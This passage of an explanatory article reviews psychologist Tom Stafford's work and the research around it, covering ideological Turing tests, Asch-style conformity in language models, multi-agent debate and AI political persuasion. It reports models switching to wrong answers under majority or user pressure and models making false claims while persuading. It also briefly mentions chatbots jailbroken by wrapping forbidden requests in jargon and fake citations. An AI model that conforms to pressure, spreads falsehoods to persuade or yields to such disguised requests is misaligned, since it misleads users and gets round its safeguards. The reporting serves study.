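Those percentages are less comparable than they look, because the pass mark differed from topic to topic. Non-vegans gave even other non-vegans' reasons an average of only 4.49 out of 7. Brand and colleagues rounded the averages, so a vegan could pass with a reason that non-vegans neither agreed nor disagreed with. When the researchers required agreement, the vegans' pass rate fell from 71 to 32 per cent.

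On average, every group rated its own side's reasons higher than the imitations its opponents had written, but usually not by much. The gap was about a quarter of a point on Brexit and almost nothing for arguments against veganism. It was largest on vaccines, where supporters gave their own side's reasons an average of 5.96 and opponents' imitations 5.21.

Brand and colleagues put every reason into the first person and removed the insults, which gave the writers some help. For example, a line about "idiots" who expect to become magnetic became a plain statement of the belief. The test therefore measures whether people know what their opponents think, not whether they could pose as them in conversation. Raters also judged only whether they agreed with a reason, so a bland one could do well.

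People who passed thought better of their opponents, but how much better depended on the pass mark. Under the stricter mark, 70 per cent of those who passed on veganism rejected the idea that their opponents are immoral, compared with 44 per cent of those who failed. Under the relative mark, the figures were 58 and 56 per cent. The larger difference may be mostly because non-vegans, who have less reason to think their opponents immoral, passed the stricter test far more often. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, people who often read about a topic or discussed it with opponents were no more likely to pass.

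Other studies have had mixed results. Econlib, an economics website, describes a forerunner from 1972, in which supporters and opponents of the Vietnam War each rejected more of the statements that the other side had written for them. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports a more positive result from 1,648 people. In a talk at Google in January 2024, Stafford called British partisans "surprisingly good" at representing their opponents' views, but the published paper leaves open whether the pass rates are surprisingly high or low.

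Stafford has also studied how reasonable people believe others to be. In 2024 he drafted a questionnaire on this, the "Faith in Reason" scale, with J. Zhu and the political scientist Kate Dommett. In February 2026 he released a follow-up on whether an election result changes people's answers. He is also the last of three authors on a 2025 paper about threats to the future of Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to one another's posts.

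### Language models under group pressure

Stafford and Vlachos had meanwhile begun to treat language models as members of the group. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to make an easy visual judgement after several actors had all given the same wrong answer, and many went along with the actors. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a version of this test on four small open models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families in *Conformity in Large Language Models*. Stafford is third of the five authors.

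They first asked each model questions without other participants and, for factual questions, kept only those it answered correctly. Then they asked again, after a transcript in which up to nine other participants had all given the same wrong answer. One model correctly named Peterhouse as the oldest college in Cambridge, then switched to King's College when everyone before it had said King's. All the models conformed to some degree, and more so as the majority grew. They also tested one model with other participants giving a random mixture of wrong answers. It gave the right answer much more often, so the length of the transcript was not the cause of the conformity.

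The models conformed most often where they were least accurate. Across 57 subjects, one model's accuracy and its rate of conformity had a correlation of −0.78, and all four models were more likely to switch answers when they had been less confident to begin with. This looks more like treating other people's answers as evidence than wanting to fit in. Doing so is sensible for anyone who is unsure, but it leads to mistakes when the majority is wrong, as it always was in this experiment by design.

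One remedy came from research on human groups. Zhu and colleagues added a "devil's advocate", an extra participant who gave a different wrong answer, and the models that had conformed most became much more independent. The remedy also helped when a user suggested a wrong answer. In one test, a Llama model trained to follow instructions agreed with the user 25 per cent of the time, but 12 per cent of the time when a second wrong answer appeared beside the user's.

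These models are small and now old, but the problem persists in newer ones. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) reports that conformity can substantially affect how well groups of models perform, and *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) examines conformity in the most advanced systems. A remedy can also go too far, since a model that ignores every majority will ignore the correct ones. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) refers to this trade-off in its title.

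### When models debate

Conformity matters most when developers have several models debate a question in the hope of a better answer. The models are usually copies of one model. Each gives an answer, reads the others' answers and revises its own, and after a few rounds the majority answer is chosen. This takes a lot of computation and often does worse than a vote on the first answers. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used findings about human groups, including those from the card chats, to explain why and to suggest improvements. Stafford is the fourth of six authors.

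They start from a mathematical result by Choi and colleagues. Suppose each copy's belief is like a tally, with 4 marks for the right answer and 6 for wrong ones. It then gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time. Five copies answer, and each adds all five answers to its tally. On average, two are right and three are wrong, so the tally now has 6 right marks out of 15, which is still 40 per cent. In symbols, if pₜ is the chance of a right answer in round t, then E[pₜ | earlier rounds] = pₜ₋₁. A particular debate may raise or lower the chance of a right answer, but on average it stays the same.

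The people who discussed the card problem in the chat did better because they had different parts of the solution and could explain them. Copies of one model tend to produce the same part, so Zhu and colleagues generate more answers than they need and start the debate with the most varied set. This makes it more likely that the set includes the right answer.

They also have each copy state its confidence from 0 to 10, and train the model to make these numbers accurate and to consider the other copies' numbers. If right answers then count double in the example above, the average tally rises to 8 marks out of 17, or 47 per cent, and debate starts to help. The training is essential because language models are often confident when they are wrong. In the 2024 experiments, a confident tone from the majority made every model more likely to conform.

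On six sets of reasoning questions, the new methods beat both ordinary debate and a simple vote. The theoretical case for variety is weaker than these results, because a wider range of starting answers can lower the chance of success, and the proof assumes it never does. If seven out of ten answers are right and the other three are all different, a vote gets the question right, but the most varied selection of four contains only one right answer. Variety should therefore help most on hard questions, where the majority is likely to be wrong. On easy questions, the confidence scores have to make up for the votes lost by selecting for variety.

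## What does he say about language models, and does it hold up?

Stafford's central claim about language models is that they persuade people mainly with facts and arguments, and that this is good news. His newsletter argues that people are reasonable, and this claim extends that argument to conversations with machines. He made the claim in December 2025 in *Language models are persuasive*, a week after *Nature* and *Science* published two large studies of the subject.

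### The two studies

For the study in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Each person exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the model to be respectful, keep to the facts and fit its case to the person's stated preferences. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew the model would try to persuade them.

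Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that support for the candidate the model argued for rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and that roughly a third of the rise remained a month later. They put the effect of political advertising on people's votes at less than one percentage point. The model had more effect on people who initially opposed that candidate. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes. Lin and colleagues also ran experiments around elections in Canada and Poland. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, summarises both studies and describes shifts of 10 points or more among opposition voters in many cases.

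The study in *Science*, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, was much larger. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasion effect is how much more these people agreed with the position afterwards, on average, than a comparison group did. If they averaged 60 out of 100 and the comparison group averaged 50, the effect would be 10 points. Stafford first described it as the change in people's answers from before the conversation to after it, and corrected this when a reader pointed out the mistake.

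The researchers gave the models one of eight strategies at random. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible had an effect of 8.3 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6. Two techniques that psychologists have promoted did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and sharing experiences. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.43 points on average. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

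### From facts to human reason

Stafford concluded that there are no "Words of Power" that open people's minds. Models persuade the way people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, and it is reasonable to respond to evidence. But a persuasive conversation no longer needs a human persuader. He expected little disruption from this, because the effects were modest, might not last or lead to action, and would meet opposing persuasion. He thought social media had surely done more damage.

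Stafford understates the results in one place. He writes that the models did not clearly outperform a static message, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 41 per cent for GPT-4o and 52 per cent for GPT-4.5. Their finding fits his own remark, in the same post, that dialogue is more persuasive than broadcasting.

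A bigger problem for his argument is that the "facts" were often false. An automated check, which agreed closely with professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of all the models' claims as accurate. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the conditions that combined the most persuasive methods, 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate. Lin and colleagues also found that models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

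Stafford replies that the false claims were a by-product of the effort to persuade, not the reason it worked. The evidence supports him here. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who co-wrote both studies, makes the same point in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*: "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". Stafford likens the models' behaviour to "bullshit" in the philosophers' sense of talk that ignores whether it is true.

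He also expects people to stop trusting models that mislead them, which would limit the problem. He compares models to books, which have been able to contain lies for thousands of years without giving writers the power to make anyone believe anything. He thinks conversation, the media, fact-checkers and events maintain enough common ground to give the side with the truer case an advantage. In the same post, he recommends Mike Caulfield's argument that people should take AI seriously as a fact-checking tool.

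### Champion debaters against AI

In December, Stafford dismissed the idea that models were capable of "superhuman" persuasion. Six months later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysing 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without knowing which, then rated it again.

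The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Another group came from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The table gives effects in points on the 0 to 100 scale, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
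|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours practising against the AI, reviewing their earlier conversations and seeing what the AI would have written in their place. Their improvement could have been due to chance.

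Stafford was therefore wrong about how persuasive models could be, at least in text, but right about how they persuade. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was only as persuasive as the coached debaters.

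The study could not determine why more claims persuade more, and whether the result reflects well on human reason depends on the explanation. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the point that matters to a particular listener. Either would be a sensible response to evidence. But people may also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims. Petty and Cacioppo, whose exam experiment Stafford had used in his essay, reported in 1984 that the sheer number of arguments swayed students with little at stake, while students with more at stake paid attention to the arguments' quality.

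The results on accuracy count more heavily against him. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. On these figures, a persuader loses nothing by being careless about accuracy, though they may gain nothing by lying. Stafford's claim that the truer side has the advantage therefore depends on correction from outside the conversation, by opponents, fact-checkers or events. Neither study tested how well that works.

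He had also doubted that persuasion by AI would lead to action. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

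Facts may play a smaller part in this result. The researchers told the AI to describe what donations achieve, but people rated it furthest ahead on helping them form a plan to act. Those ratings are also weak evidence, because people who have just decided to give may think better of the whole conversation.

Stafford's doubt about whether the effects would last has held up better. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. After about four and a half months, the researchers offered people from the charity experiment a new £1 bonus and found that the experiment had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

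### Attention, trust and power

Stafford responded to the study in a June 2026 post titled "AI systems out-persuade expert humans. Panic?" (quoted at length in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*). He again called persuasion by facts good news, because it limits what anyone can be persuaded of to "what can reasonably be claimed about reality". He added that people have a good deal of "native scepticism" and can choose whether to be open to persuasion. Participants in the study gave each conversation about 14 minutes of sincere attention, which he thinks may be far more than most people give opposing views in daily life.

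Hackenburg and colleagues agree that such conversations are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. The point applies more to unwanted messages, which people can ignore, than to chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people consult by choice every week, sometimes about politics. Scepticism also gave limited protection in the experiments. Of the people who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

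A separate experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, reported in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), bears on Stafford's claim that models need people's trust. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then tried to change their minds. Some participants first read a warning that the model's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning also showed OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

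Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, so the warning reduced the model's effect by 28 per cent. People who saw that warning also wrote more and argued back more. Trust does matter, as Stafford says, but most of the effect remained despite the warning. The warning was about the model's politics, not its errors, and the model had been instructed to be truthful. People can evidently lose trust in a model for reasons unrelated to its reliability, and for similar reasons they might keep trusting an inaccurate model that seems to favour their side.

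Hackenburg and colleagues raise a worry about power that Stafford barely addresses in his argument. Governments, companies and well-funded campaigns may get the best models first. Even if everyone can use them, the developers could decide which positions people can use the models to argue for. The researchers also think cheap persuasion could help small charities and local campaigners compete with richer rivals.

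Stafford's point that opponents will be persuading people too is only a partial answer, because it assumes that both sides have comparable tools. A campaign can also mislead people who reason well by telling them only true facts and leaving out the inconvenient ones. His December conclusion that "we should have no special fear of language models" therefore goes further than his evidence. The experiments show that information persuades better than psychological tricks, but they don't show that true information will prevail.

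### Biros and tools for thought

Stafford is gloomier about what language models will do to writing. In *AI will be the biro of thought* (2025), he compares them to the ballpoint pen. He thinks biros write worse than fountain pens but have replaced them almost everywhere because they are so cheap. He argues that machine text only has to be good enough to displace human prose in the same way, and that human prose will survive as a luxury, like the fountain pen people bring out to sign a wedding register.

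To support this, he cites the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that more efficient steam engines increased total coal use. When engines need half as much coal for the same work, coal use still rises if people want more than twice as much work. Stafford expects the same effect as text becomes easier to produce, with companies and websites producing far more of it at lower quality.

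He is probably right about the quantity of text, but readers have limited time, so much of the new text may go unread. The comparison is weakest on quality, because a biro writes much as it did decades ago, while language models keep improving. In the charity experiment, people rated the AI's arguments as stronger than the professional canvassers' and found the AI more empathetic. That makes it hard to believe that people will choose machine text only because it is cheaper.

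His alternative is AI that helps people think. In *London calling / Tools for Thought*, Stafford endorsed the ideas of Advait Sarkar, a Microsoft researcher who wants AI to question and challenge its users instead of doing their thinking for them. He has a similar hope for groups. In *Reasoning in groups, with human and artificial agents*, a talk at Cambridge in May, Stafford (2026) described the ambition of designing artificial agents that contribute usefully to a discussion. The evidence from his own work is modest so far, since the question-asking chatbot made participation more even but did not make people more accurate.

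Stafford uses AI sparingly in his newsletter. *Predicting human behaviour* (July 2026) ends with the declaration "I write all the words and think all the thoughts myself." He used Gemini to check his spelling and grammar, and Claude to make the plots.

### Can models predict people?

That July post is about companies and researchers who use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. One company, Simile, says it is developing a model "that predicts human behavior in any situation, at any scale". Most of the post's criticism comes from a talk by Dokyun Lee, a business-school researcher at Boston University.

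Lee distinguishes between filling gaps in data and going beyond them. Suppose a model has learned how many people take the bus when the fare is £1, £2 or £3. Repeating those figures is easy, and estimating the number at £2.50 is not much harder, but doing either doesn't show that the model can predict what would happen if buses were free. Lee thinks language models can repeat and fill gaps in data on human behaviour, but doubts that they can predict behaviour in situations beyond those data. He adds that their training data may already contain the answers to the tests that seem to show they can, and that a small change in the wording of a question can reverse a model's answer. Predictions about new situations are also the hardest to check, because there are no data on them yet.

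Stafford extends the criticism to psychology as a whole. He argues that any model that summarises past behaviour without explaining why people do what they do will have limits. He concludes that, to the extent that a situation is new, language models will be "useless" for predicting how people respond.

Published test results are more mixed. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and three colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished experiments, whose results the model could not have been recalling. This is good evidence against "useless", although new survey experiments often resemble old ones.

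James Bisbee and colleagues, also in 2024, found problems much closer to those Lee describes. They had ChatGPT answer political survey questions as a range of imaginary Americans. The averages were close to those from real people, but the answers varied too little, and they changed with the wording of the prompt and the month the researchers asked. A plausible average isn't enough for a pollster who wants to know how a particular group will react.

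Researchers can also partly solve Lee's problem of checking predictions by recording a model's forecast before an event and comparing it with what happens, as they would for a human forecaster. One success would not guarantee the next, but a long record across different kinds of event would help them judge the model's reliability.

Stafford also can't rely on a general rule that language models never get beyond their training data. In late 2026, AI models proved several mathematical conjectures that nobody had fully proved before, so they had no complete proof to repeat. This doesn't settle whether models can predict how people will behave in new situations. A mathematical proof follows from known rules, and a computer can check each step. Nobody has comparable rules for how voters will respond to an unprecedented crisis, and the voters may change their behaviour as it unfolds.

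### Alignment, catastrophic risk and regulation

Stafford has said very little about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. His one known comment is an aside in the biro post, where he links to a news story as another instalment in the chronicles of "AI alignment is hard actually". The story is about researchers who got chatbots to answer forbidden requests by hiding them in academic jargon and invented citations.

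He has no known position on whether AI could cause a catastrophe or how governments should regulate it. None of the newsletter posts Stafford (2026) published from May to September has a title about either subject. His advice not to fear language models was about their influence on public opinion, not the dangers of advanced AI in general.
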